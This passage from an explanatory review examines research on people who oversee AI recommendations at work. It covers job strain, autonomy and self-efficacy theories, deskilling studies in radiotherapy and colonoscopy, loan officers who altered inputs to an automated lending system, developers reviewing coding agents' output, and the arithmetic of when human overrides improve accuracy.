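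Students who saw the detailed reasons gave an average rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for those who saw the brief statement. This difference is small. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the brief statement would have the higher rating only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers report results for six of the ten scenarios, and the difference was statistically significant in two of them. When asked about autonomy in working with AI at the end of the study, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The students also made no real decisions and only imagined how they would feel about them.

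Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes it seem as if the AI has already done the analysis and the person only has to approve the result. This fits the MIT Solve experiment, where a written rationale made evaluators more likely to accept the AI's assessment on matters of judgement. If explanations make people defer more to the AI, those who feel less in control after reading them may be partly right.

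The researchers also found that students who were more open to new experiences felt slightly more autonomous when given detailed reasons, and they recommend adapting explanations to users' personalities. A difference of 0.06 points is weak support for that recommendation, particularly because they compared many groups of students by personality, age, gender and experience with AI.

### Ten minutes with a perfect AI

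In all these experiments, people felt more in control when they had more say over the decision or the help, or when the AI seemed to have done less of the thinking. The differences ranged from about a tenth of a point out of five in the study of explanations to about one point out of seven in the drone experiment. None of the studies shows what such a difference means for someone who does the job every day. Faas and colleagues estimate that their participants spent only about ten minutes using the system. Each of the ten flights ended in an emergency, whereas a real supervisor mostly watches drones that need no help.

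The drone experiment's most serious limitation is probably that its AI never made mistakes. An operator given one option can be no more accurate than the AI that selects it. Suppose people with a choice save 65 per cent of drones. Restricting them to one option then helps if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, but does harm if it is right only half the time. A fallible AI would also sometimes offer an operator only an action she can see is wrong. She might feel far more restricted than the participants did, and it is hard to guess whether she would blame herself for pressing the button.

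Most of the participants were also new to the work. Faas and colleagues suggest that restrictions might affect expert drone pilots more than expert overseers, who may be used to intervening only occasionally. The three-month study by Faas and colleagues offers some evidence from a real job, in which tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant. The tutors felt mostly autonomous, but one wanted more than the two verdicts the software offered, and another got around this limit by referring some decisions to teaching assistants.

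Experienced workers can also take back control in ways that a short experiment doesn't allow. Faas and colleagues describe a case study, by Strich and colleagues, of loan officers who mainly entered information into an AI system and told applicants its decisions. The officers couldn't change the decisions, so they began to manipulate the information they entered.

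## Does loss of control cause strain and lower self-efficacy?

A ten-minute experiment with drones can't show whether losing control harms people who do such work every day. *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (Karasek, 1979) presents the best-known theory on this question, which is that strain depends on how a job's demands, such as workload and time pressure, combine with the decision latitude it gives. Karasek tested the theory on national survey data from Sweden and the United States.

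### Four kinds of job

Karasek's model sorts jobs into four types. The names below follow Niehaus and colleagues, and the examples are hypothetical.

| | Low decision latitude | High decision latitude |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | Stressful job: a nurse who must answer constant alerts in a prescribed way | Active job: a nurse with just as many alerts who decides how to respond to each |
| Low demands | Passive job: a clerk who approves a few recommendations an hour with one click | Quiet job: a clerk with a few cases an hour who decides how to investigate them |

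The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) explains that the model predicts illness and behaviour separately. The risk of stress-related illness is highest in stressful jobs. As for behaviour, people in active jobs develop new skills, while those in passive jobs lose skills and initiative. The model therefore predicts that the nurse in the stressful job will become exhausted or anxious, while the one-click approver will mainly become less capable. Niehaus and colleagues add that passive jobs can also damage health, because people have too little to do.

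If the clerk's employer raises her target from ten approvals an hour to two hundred, her job changes from passive to stressful, even though the software stays the same.

Approving can also be more tiring than it looks. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes the burden of checking large amounts of AI output from the loss of vigilance caused by having too little to do. He warns that both can affect the same person on the same day, and that they need almost opposite remedies. More checking may keep a bored operator alert, but it would make things worse for an overloaded one.

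Karasek's central claim is that the effect of demands on strain depends on latitude. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, heavy demands add one point of strain for people with high latitude and five for people with low latitude. Researchers who studied only managers would then conclude that demands hardly matter, while those who studied only assembly-line workers would conclude that demands matter a great deal. Karasek thought his model could resolve such contradictions in earlier research.

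If he is right, a hospital can reduce its nurses' strain by letting them decide how to respond to alerts, even if the number of alerts stays the same. The same change would reduce strain much less for a clerk who has little work.

### Autonomy as a need

*Self-determination theory*, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives a different reason to expect harm. It holds that people have basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence (a sense of mastery) and relatedness (good relationships with others), and that they do worse when these needs go unmet. Autonomy therefore matters in itself, whereas latitude in Karasek's model matters mainly because it helps people cope with demands. The theory implies that operators who only click to approve decisions are badly off even when demands are low.

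Autonomy in this theory means acting willingly, with or without guidance. A nurse who follows a mandatory sepsis protocol because she thinks it is sensible can feel autonomous, while a colleague who follows it only to avoid discipline doesn't. The theory therefore predicts that a mandatory response does most harm to operators who disagree with it.

*Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) uses the same three needs to explain why people find work meaningful. In earlier research it cites, the needs together accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how meaningful people found their work, and relatedness mattered most. An AI system could therefore make a job less meaningful by replacing contact with colleagues, even if it left every decision to the operator.

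### Evidence on control and strain

To show that recommendations cause strain by taking away control, researchers would have to establish that recommendations reduce control and that reduced control causes strain. The drone and snowshoe experiments tested the first step by randomly assigning people to different degrees of choice. Evidence for the second step comes mostly from surveys, since researchers can't easily assign people to years of low control.

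*Occupational stress among health care workers*, an early test of Karasek's model, surveyed employees of hospitals and nursing homes in New Jersey, and 289 of the 771 who received the questionnaire returned it. Those who described their jobs as high in demands and low in latitude reported more burnout, depression, job dissatisfaction and physical symptoms of stress. The link remained after the analysis adjusted for factors such as age, education and working hours.

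This result supports the prediction that strain is highest in jobs with high demands and low latitude, but it is weaker evidence that the two interact. If high demands always added two points of strain and low latitude always added another two, strain would still be highest in jobs with both. People also rated both their jobs and their own condition, and someone who is depressed may see her job as more demanding and less free.

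The German survey that Niehaus and colleagues analysed is closer to operators' work. In 2019, telephone interviewers asked employees how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next work step. The analysis covered 6,153 people and separated information and communication technology, such as office software, from machines and tools. The table shows how features of work varied with how often people received instructions. A value of 0.10 means that when instructions were one standard deviation more frequent, the feature was a tenth of a standard deviation higher.

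| Feature of work | Instructions from information technology | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to organise one's work | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Freedom to choose an approach to the task | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Repetition of the same steps | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Information overload | No clear link | 0.13 |
| Physical exhaustion | No clear link | 0.10 |
| Feeling drained | No clear link | 0.07 |
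| Emotional exhaustion | No clear link | No clear link |

People who received more instructions had less control, whether the instructions came from machines or information technology. But only instructions from machines were associated with signs of burnout, and those associations were small. Loss of control can't easily explain this difference, because instructions from information technology were associated with a larger loss of freedom.

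Karasek's model might still explain it if machines also made work more demanding. The evidence for that is mixed, since information overload rose only with instructions from machines, while physical stress rose only with instructions from information technology. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work with information technology have more control to begin with and can lose some without harm. They also mention the *job demands–resources model*, a later theory in which other resources, such as support from colleagues, can make up for low control. The survey didn't test either explanation.

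People can also have too much control. Niehaus and colleagues describe a model by the psychologist Peter Warr in which more control improves mental health up to a point and then harms it. A newly qualified nurse might find it more stressful to decide alone whether a patient has sepsis than to follow a protocol. The model doesn't specify where that point lies, so it is hard to test.

### Experiments with alerts and automation

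Automation often reduces both demands and decision latitude, as it did for the drone supervisors who had only one option. Niehaus and colleagues cite Wickens and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 experiments, in which automation reduced workload as long as it worked properly. Karasek's model would then class many operators' jobs as passive rather than stressful, and the main danger in passive jobs is loss of skill.

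Alerts can have mixed effects on the same person. In an experiment reported in *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013), people operated an unmanned ground vehicle, a visually demanding task. Some heard spoken or other audible alerts, and others had a driving aid. Operators with the alerts performed better and worried less, but reported more time pressure and effort. A single stress score could have averaged out these changes. Because the alerts added information without dictating a response, the experiment provides evidence about the demands of alerts but little evidence about loss of control.

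Zeuge, Lemmer and colleagues, in *To be or not to be stressed*, came closer to testing control itself. They asked 51 people in four countries to imagine being overworked, with technology that left them free to carry on, nudged them to stop or forced them to stop. People reported more stress when forced to stop than in either of the other cases. This is some evidence that a rule enforced by software can be stressful even when it is meant to protect people by reducing their work. But the sample was small, the situation was imaginary, and the participants were losing control over when to work, not over a decision about a patient or a train.

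None of these experiments let some operators reject an AI's recommendations, prevented others from doing so, and then tracked both groups' strain over weeks of work. The claim that losing control over recommendations causes lasting strain is therefore an inference from short experiments and from surveys of other kinds of work.

### Surveys of people who work with AI

Surveys of AI at work have found modest effects. Nikolova cites nationally representative research from Finland and Germany in which AI had no large effect on workers' well-being. In one of the German studies, working with AI lowered job satisfaction by only about 0.05 standard deviations. She also cites a survey of nearly 5,000 British employees in which heavier users of AI software reported greater autonomy and more meaningful work, but also more fear of losing their jobs. These surveys cover AI users in general, many of whom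 choose when to use it, so their averages could easily conceal a different effect on operators who have to respond to every alert.

Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI, which looked more directly at oversight. Those who had to oversee the AI closely reported 12 per cent more mental fatigue. Some described a "fog" or "buzzing" in the head after long exchanges with AI tools. People who could confidently hand over repetitive tasks felt much better. The likely cause of the fatigue is the added demand of checking. Close oversight may give operators more control over the result but also tire them, so a company that wants its staff to scrutinise AI output has to give them time for it.

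*Governing algorithms, empowering people* (Patnaik, Gnankob and Nanda, 2026) surveyed 290 employees of Indian organisations that use AI in human resources, for example to rate performance or draw up schedules. Employees who saw more human involvement in these decisions reported less *technostress*, the strain of coping with new or demanding technology. Those with less technostress in turn felt more autonomous.

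The AI helped make decisions about the employees, who weren't operators themselves. The human in the loop was someone else, such as a manager who could correct an unfair rating. The employees' answers suggest that having someone to appeal to is reassuring, but they aren't evidence of how the manager felt about checking the ratings.

Patnaik and colleagues also reverse Karasek's causal order. In their model, technostress reduces autonomy by using up the energy and attention people need to act independently, whereas in Karasek's, low control leads to strain. Survey data collected at a single point in time fit both accounts equally well. Both may be true, in which case exhaustion could make an operator less willing to challenge the system, and her lack of influence could exhaust her further.

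### What a count of 216 sources can show

The number of publications on the subject can make the case for harm look stronger than it is. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, searched for literature on the dangers of AI to workers and ended up with 216 sources. Of these, 99 dealt with stress, fatigue and more intense work, 93 with threats to workers' agency, autonomy and voice, and 35 with the loss of skills.

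Only 52 of the 99 sources on stress and 33 of the 93 on autonomy were primary research. The rest included reviews, opinion pieces and media reports. Most of the primary research in the review as a whole was cross-sectional, with data from a single point in time. The researchers chose their 14 categories of hazard before the review began, and they left out publications that dealt only with AI's benefits to workers.

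These were reasonable choices for a list of possible hazards, and Schulte and colleagues state that their counts don't measure how large or certain a hazard is. The review is good evidence that many people worry about stress and autonomy, but it can't show whether AI makes the average operator more stressed, because it would have excluded any study that found only an improvement.

### Does adding a human help?

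If AI makes work feel worse by removing human contact and judgement, putting a person back should help. Nikolova tested this in late 2025 with 2,172 Dutch adults. They read about a 40-year-old man on an assembly line whose factory was introducing a safety system. The system would spot hazards and signs of fatigue, and suggest responses such as taking a break. Nikolova randomly varied whether respondents read that the system consisted of trained human supervisors, AI, or both. Respondents then rated how the worker would feel about his job and how well the system respected workers.

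The table shows how the ratings differed from those for human supervisors alone, in standard deviations.

| Rating | AI only | AI and human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness of the work | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value of the work | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |

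Adding human supervisors to the AI made almost no difference, contrary to Nikolova's expectation. The effects on the job itself were small, since a drop of 0.15 standard deviations is roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Respondents considered the three systems about equally effective, so doubts about safety probably don't explain the lower ratings.

The descriptions differed in how the monitoring was done, not only in who did it, as Nikolova writes. The human supervisors walked around the factory. The AI monitored workers through cameras and sensors in their helmets, and continued to do so when human supervisors were added. Respondents may have objected to the constant surveillance, which adding supervisors did not reduce. The large effects on privacy and dignity fit this explanation. A better test would include human supervisors who watch through the same cameras.

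The experiment concerned a hypothetical job in which AI did safety monitoring of the worker, rather than the worker supervising the AI. Fewer than half of the respondents were in work, although the results were similar for those who were. Respondents also answered questions about how stressful the job was and how likely it was to cause mental health problems, but the paper doesn't report their answers. The experiment is therefore evidence that a human in the loop doesn't automatically make AI more acceptable to workers, but it provides no evidence about strain.

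### How people come to believe in their own ability

The psychologist Albert Bandura set out the theory of self-efficacy in *Self-efficacy* (1977) to explain why psychological treatments change behaviour. He argued that people's belief in their own ability determines whether they try to cope with a difficulty, how much effort they make and how long they keep going. The strongest source of this belief is mastery, the experience of succeeding at the task oneself. People also draw on watching others succeed, on encouragement and on their own physical state, such as whether their heart is racing.

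An operator who only approves recommendations gets little experience of mastery. If the train runs on time, the rail controller can't tell whether she or the software deserves the credit. By Bandura's reasoning, she should become less confident, make less effort to form her own view and give up more easily when a manager questions an override. Fewer overrides would give her even less experience of being right. Each step is plausible, but the sequence is inferred from his theory.

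Researchers in Germany measured self-efficacy directly in an experiment with 122 people, most of them students, who played hiring managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants could listen to six applicants' recorded introductions before choosing one applicant. One group worked without support. A second saw a computer's ranking of the applicants before listening to the recordings. A third made a choice first, then saw the ranking and could change that choice. The researchers didn't tell participants that the ranking was always right.

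Participants rated statements about their self-efficacy on a seven-point scale, both in the task itself (such as whether they were convinced they could succeed, with or without help) and in personnel selection in general. Both kinds of self-efficacy rose most among people who chose first and saw the ranking afterwards. These participants were also more satisfied with their decisions.

People who saw the ranking first became more confident in their ability at the task over the five rounds, which the researchers hadn't expected. People without support showed no clear change. Those who saw the ranking first also didn't feel reliably less responsible, less interested or more bored than the others. AI support therefore raised self-efficacy in this experiment, and raised it more when people had to make their own decision first.

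The likely reason is feedback. In 84 per cent of cases, the ranking confirmed the choice a participant in the third group had already made. This is close to the experience of mastery Bandura described, because people had done the work and then learned that they were apparently right. The result therefore depends on a reliable system and a manageable task. By the last two rounds, almost everyone was choosing one of the best applicants. In a harder task, a system that often contradicted people might undermine their confidence, and would do so unfairly if the system was wrong.

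Self-efficacy is a belief, so it can be mistaken. An operator who has approved a thousand correct recommendations may feel sure that she could do the job alone until the system fails and she finds that she can't. To learn whether she has kept her skills, researchers have to test her without the system, as the snowshoe researchers did.

There is less evidence from real workplaces. At a Swedish government agency, software proposes decisions on benefit applications, and officials remain formally responsible for them. In interviews, the officials described themselves as keeping the system running. They believed the system couldn't be wrong and thought less of their own competence by comparison. Bandura's theory would predict this, but nobody had measured their confidence before the agency introduced the software.

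### Moral distress

People feel *moral distress* when they believe they know the right thing to do but something, such as a rule or a superior, prevents them from doing it. The nurse Melissa Beebe was in this position when she drew blood after a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong.

Unlike the strain in Karasek's model, the strain of losing control doesn't require a heavy workload. One alert on a quiet night is enough if a nurse has to act on it against her judgement. A questionnaire about decision latitude could easily miss this strain, since she may have plenty of freedom in the rest of her job.

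An operator who still examines every case but has to approve decisions she thinks are wrong may suffer a great deal of moral distress, while one who has stopped forming her own view and simply approves what the system proposes has nothing to be distressed about. A hospital that found little moral distress among its nurses would therefore need to check whether they agreed with the alerts or had stopped judging them.

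The survey of Romanian nurses suggests that moral distress can both wear nurses down and lead them to resist a system. But the survey linked this distress to fatigue from alerts, not to being forced to follow them.

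## What happens to operators over months of use?

An operator who examines every recommendation in her first week with a system may no longer do so by her fortieth. To see how such habits develop, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed cancer specialists through their first year of routinely using AI to plan radiation treatment (*From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, 2026).

### A year in radiation oncology

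A radiation plan has to give a tumour enough radiation to destroy it while sparing the organs around it. Ehsan and colleagues studied a hospital group with five sites in North America, where specialists called dosimetrists draw up these plans, medical physicists look after the machines, and radiation oncologists direct the patient's care. A commercial AI system, which the researchers call RadPlan, began drafting the plans for staff to review and adjust. The study involved 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 administrators. Over the year, the researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops, and 52 sessions in which they asked staff to think aloud as they worked.

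In the early results, planning became 15 per cent faster, the plans improved slightly, and staff said they felt more confident. But the researchers also saw people trying fewer alternatives. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan, because it looked "good enough". She could still make more, but later said that she might be skipping some of her usual "tinkering". Plan quality remained acceptable, so the change didn't show up in the hospital's figures. Some of the time saved may have come from exploring fewer alternatives.

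Staff also reported approving plans too quickly and relying less on their own instincts. A senior oncologist said his intuition was "rusting". He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. How much staff relied on the AI depended on the case. Even sceptics thought it reasonable to accept its plans quickly for simple tumours, while another senior oncologist ignored its plan for a palliative patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted the AI in complex cases too.

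After about six months, the complaints became more specific. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the system. A physicist admitted to sometimes doubting themselves when they disagreed with the AI, as Bandura's theory of self-efficacy would predict.

The researchers tried to check these reports once, by asking "a couple of" dosimetrists at a workshop to make a plan without AI. The dosimetrists managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because so few people took part and the paper gives no earlier times for comparison. The dosimetrists might also have regained their speed after a few days of practice.

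Ehsan and colleagues infer that, over the year, small changes in habit went unnoticed, then led to a lasting loss of skill and confidence, and finally threatened staff's professional identity. Early on, staff called the system a "teammate" or "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "button-pushers", although the hospital hadn't downgraded anyone's role.

The evidence is strongest for the first step, because the researchers watched people work. The evidence for skill loss comes almost entirely from what staff said about themselves. The study had no comparison group of similar clinicians working without AI, so a heavier caseload or general anxiety about AI could explain some of the complaints. Participants also influenced one another. In one workshop, a remark about losing clinical instincts led others to describe near-misses that they had never connected with skill loss. By the sixth month,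 the researchers had added a display of colleagues' reasoning in response to staff's worries, so the later months don't show what effect the original software would have had.

The accounts may still be accurate, since people who have planned treatments for 15 years are well placed to notice that they have slowed down. Self-reports can also understate a loss. Ehsan and colleagues cite research in which people's skills declined as they used AI, even though they believed they were improving.

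### Why did English clinicians welcome AI?

In England, people in the same professions were much more positive. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues interviewed 32 oncologists, clinical scientists, radiographers and dosimetrists at five regional cancer centres that had used AI for at least a year. The AI outlined the healthy organs near a tumour on a CT scan so that staff could plan how to protect them. A scan can contain up to a hundred images, and a clinical scientist quoted in King's College London's *Cancer clinicians welcome AI that supports human expertise* (2026) said that outlining the organs by hand took between half an hour and two hours per patient, while the AI could produce a draft in five or ten minutes.

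Staff in all the professions were overwhelmingly positive. They still corrected the outlines, and the oncologist remained responsible for approving them. Baeza and colleagues call this a *partial discard*, in which professionals hand over the routine part of a task but keep authority over the result.

The two groups had handed over different parts of the work to AI. An outline is one of the inputs to a treatment plan, and most of the difficult judgement comes later, when staff weigh the dose to the tumour against the harm to each organ. RadPlan proposed how to make that trade-off. One English oncologist said that clinicians' expertise wasn't "drawing around lumps and bumps", but might have felt differently about an AI that drafted the whole plan.

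Mistakes were also easier to see in England. Interviewees said the AI made basic errors, especially when a patient's anatomy or the centre's own practice differed from the system's assumptions. A radiographer can see on the scan when an outline cuts through the middle of a bladder. Errors in a treatment plan are harder to spot because several quite different plans may be valid. A physicist in the North American study said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, "even when they're not perfect". Visible errors probably help staff correct the draft and stay alert, because they are regular reminders that the system needs checking.

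Both groups had worked with AI for about a year or longer, so length of use doesn't explain the difference, but the studies' methods might. Baeza and colleagues interviewed each person once, and a single interview can easily miss a gradual change that the person hasn't noticed. Ehsan and colleagues paid particular attention to skill loss and kept returning to it with the same people for months, which may have made it seem more important than it was.

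Some interviewees in the two studies gave almost the same answer about losing the AI, but the researchers interpreted it differently. When Baeza and colleagues asked what would happen if the AI disappeared, an English oncologist replied, "We cannot do without AI", which they present as a sign of support. Ehsan and colleagues treat the North American dosimetrist's fear of falling behind without RadPlan as a sign of lost skill. Both people may have had more patients than they could handle by hand. The English centres were treating more patients than before, and one interviewee said that without AI they would have had to hire more staff or risk longer delays. To separate lost skill from a lack of time, researchers would have to give staff enough time to work without AI and then judge the quality of that work.

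People can also welcome a tool and worry about its effects. *Contouring in transition* surveyed 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds of whom used AI to draw outlines. Of these users, 92 per cent found it helpful, but nearly half of all respondents were concerned that trainees would learn less anatomy. Drawing outlines by hand may be good practice for beginners even if experts find it tedious.

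### Do doctors lose skills they stop using?

The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Endoscopists look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others.

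The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

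However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent examining the bowel. The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance.

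The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. In the same three months, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these, also below the original 28.4 per cent. If the AI helped at all, and nothing else had changed, they should have found more than before. The difference could be due to chance, or the patients or working conditions may have changed in ways the analysis didn't capture. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look too good, because doctors who were used to it did worse in the examinations without it.

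*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates in the table aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

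| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither they nor the six experienced doctors did reliably better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change among them. The many months of ordinary experience they had gained by then might also have hidden a loss of skill. The result for the experienced doctors is more informative, and it is hard to reconcile with a lasting decline as large as the Polish one.

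Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using the system. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing their ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may feel less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. Lost attention and lost skill would have the same effect on a patient examined on a day without AI, but a hospital could reverse lost attention much faster.

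Two other studies give some reassurance. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI held steady over three years, although doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the later independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to settle whether AI helps beginners learn, but the result is a reason not to assume that it always hinders them.

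### Loan officers who changed the inputs

Operators may lose the authority to use skills they still have, as happened to the loan officers who manipulated an AI's inputs. For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) interviewed 39 loan consultants and 14 managers at a large German bank, and 11 people at the company that supplied its software. The software originally made recommendations that consultants could change or ignore. From 2017, a new version decided on private loans of up to $100,000 and set the terms, and consultants could not overrule or fully explain its decisions.

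Some experienced consultants worked out which of a customer's details affected the system's decisions. The system tended to reject people who had only recently moved to Germany, but it didn't check the length of stay against another source. One consultant said that changing the length of stay from one year to two could turn a rejection into an approval. Another talked about doing this for a customer who seemed "nice", and perhaps also "to get back a certain capability".

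The supplier could see when a consultant changed an entry and tried again after a rejection, and it introduced software to detect such patterns. According to its former chief executive, the company usually did not act on individual cases, partly because consultants also correct honest mistakes, but it responded when it found a cluster in one branch. The bank was liable for any losses from deliberate manipulation.

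This case makes ratification harder to measure. The bank's records would show consultants accepting every decision the system made, even though some of them had changed the outcome. An operator who has no official way to override a system may use an unofficial one, and then nobody records her reasons or checks whether she was right. The interviews can't show how many consultants did this, but the supplier thought it was common enough to build a system to detect it.

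The workaround wasn't necessarily good for the bank or its customers. Managers had introduced the system partly because they blamed high default rates on consultants' inconsistent and subjective decisions, and defaults fell afterwards. A consultant who alters a form because she likes the customer brings some of that subjectivity back. She may also alter it because she knows something relevant that the form has no field for, and the entry doesn't show which reason she had.

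Consultants' reactions depended heavily on their previous work. Those who used to decide on loans themselves felt that the system had reduced them to data entry assistants. Others had come from the bank's front desk or had little lending experience, and could work as loan consultants only because the software made the decisions. This second group felt empowered. One was pleased that "you can't actually make mistakes" and another that a rejected customer had nothing to argue about. Both groups did the same job and lacked control over the decision, so as experienced consultants retire, a bank might hear fewer complaints even if consultants have no more influence than before.

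*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) found a similar arrangement in the United States. The researchers interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, including five bank employees who had to explain automated loan decisions to customers. They use the term *accountability-authority asymmetry* for cases where a worker answers for a decision that the system made. Clinicians also had to answer for the result, but they could reject the system's suggestions, so they needed explanations that helped them check the system, while bank staff needed explanations they could give to customers.

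### Developers who oversee software agents

Software developers have much more freedom than the loan consultants because they can usually stop an AI agent, reject its code or write the code themselves. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they used this freedom. Almost all used agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company.

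Developers exercised much of their control before the agent started. Some wrote standing instructions or listed files that the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent, divided the work into small pieces and specified which approach they wanted. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code personally when the agent kept failing to produce what was wanted. A developer who has done this has already made many of the important decisions, so even a quick approval at the end may be more than a formality.

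Developers rarely watched the agent work. Most looked at its reasoning only if something seemed wrong, such as when it took unusually long. The researchers suspect this was reasonable because the tasks were small, so the agent soon finished and the developer could review the result. That would no longer hold if developers began handing over larger tasks in one go.

The developers found the code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One described having only a "very surface level" understanding of it and spent a long time trying to change a font size. Whenever an agent corrected a mistake, developers also felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else.

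These interviews can't show whether the developers' own programming had got worse, because someone may find unfamiliar code hard to read, such as a colleague's, without having lost any skill. But familiarity also matters for oversight, because developers who approved a program instead of writing it have to work out later why it works as it does and where it is likely to fail, possibly after something has already gone wrong.

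How closely developers read the code depended on what they needed it for. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Another, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked and base decisions on the answer.

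## When does less human discretion give better decisions?

Taking discretion away from an operator makes decisions worse only if she was using it well, and people often don't. Two judges may treat the same file differently, and so may one judge on two different days, but a fixed scoring rule gives the same answer every time. An operator who overrides the rule brings back some of that inconsistency and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

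### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. An operator reviews them all and overrides 100, correcting 30 errors and introducing 70 new ones. That leaves 900 + 30 − 70 = 860 right answers, so accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent.

This operator finds the system's errors at three times the rate of chance, since 100 cases picked at random would include only about 10 errors. She still lowers accuracy, because the system's right answers outnumber its errors by nine to one and she has far more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. Overrides raise accuracy only if they correct more errors than they create, which in yes-or-no cases means that more than half of them must be right. To reach that level, she would have to be more than five times better than chance at picking out errors if the system is right 90 per cent of the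 time, and more than 25 times better if it is right 98 per cent of the time.

Errors rarely cost the same, though. Let $B$ be the average cost of the errors an operator corrects, $A$ the average cost of those she creates, and $q$ the share of her overrides that are right. Her overrides help if

$$qB > (1-q)A, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If 30 overrides are right and 70 are wrong, overriding is worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 2.3 times as much harm as each new one. This comparison leaves out the time the operator spends reviewing all 1,000 cases. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same kind of threshold for a single choice between a safe and a risky action.

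Whether an override adds or removes caution therefore matters a lot. If missing a case of sepsis is 20 times as bad as checking a healthy patient, a nurse who checks a patient the software considers safe needs to be right only about 5 per cent of the time, while a nurse who dismisses an alert has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, dismissing every alert unread was right in only 86 per cent of cases. An employer could reasonably let staff add caution freely but restrict their power to remove it, as Spain does with its police risk scores.

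### Doctors who overrule an AI

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to do this calculation with real decisions. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could change their own answer.

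Based on the study's counts, the AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. When physicians departed from its answers, they avoided 31 of its errors but got 67 cases wrong that it had got right. Overall, they were right in 608 cases, or 82.6 per cent. About a third of their departures were right, much as in the invented example.

Physicians alone had scored 70.8 per cent, so a hospital that compared doctors with and without the AI would see a gain of 12 points. It would not see that the AI alone would have scored five points higher still. However, exam questions put human discretion at a disadvantage, because physicians had no patient to examine and so could hardly know anything about the case that the AI didn't. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which tends to make people follow advice less.

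### Hiring managers and judges

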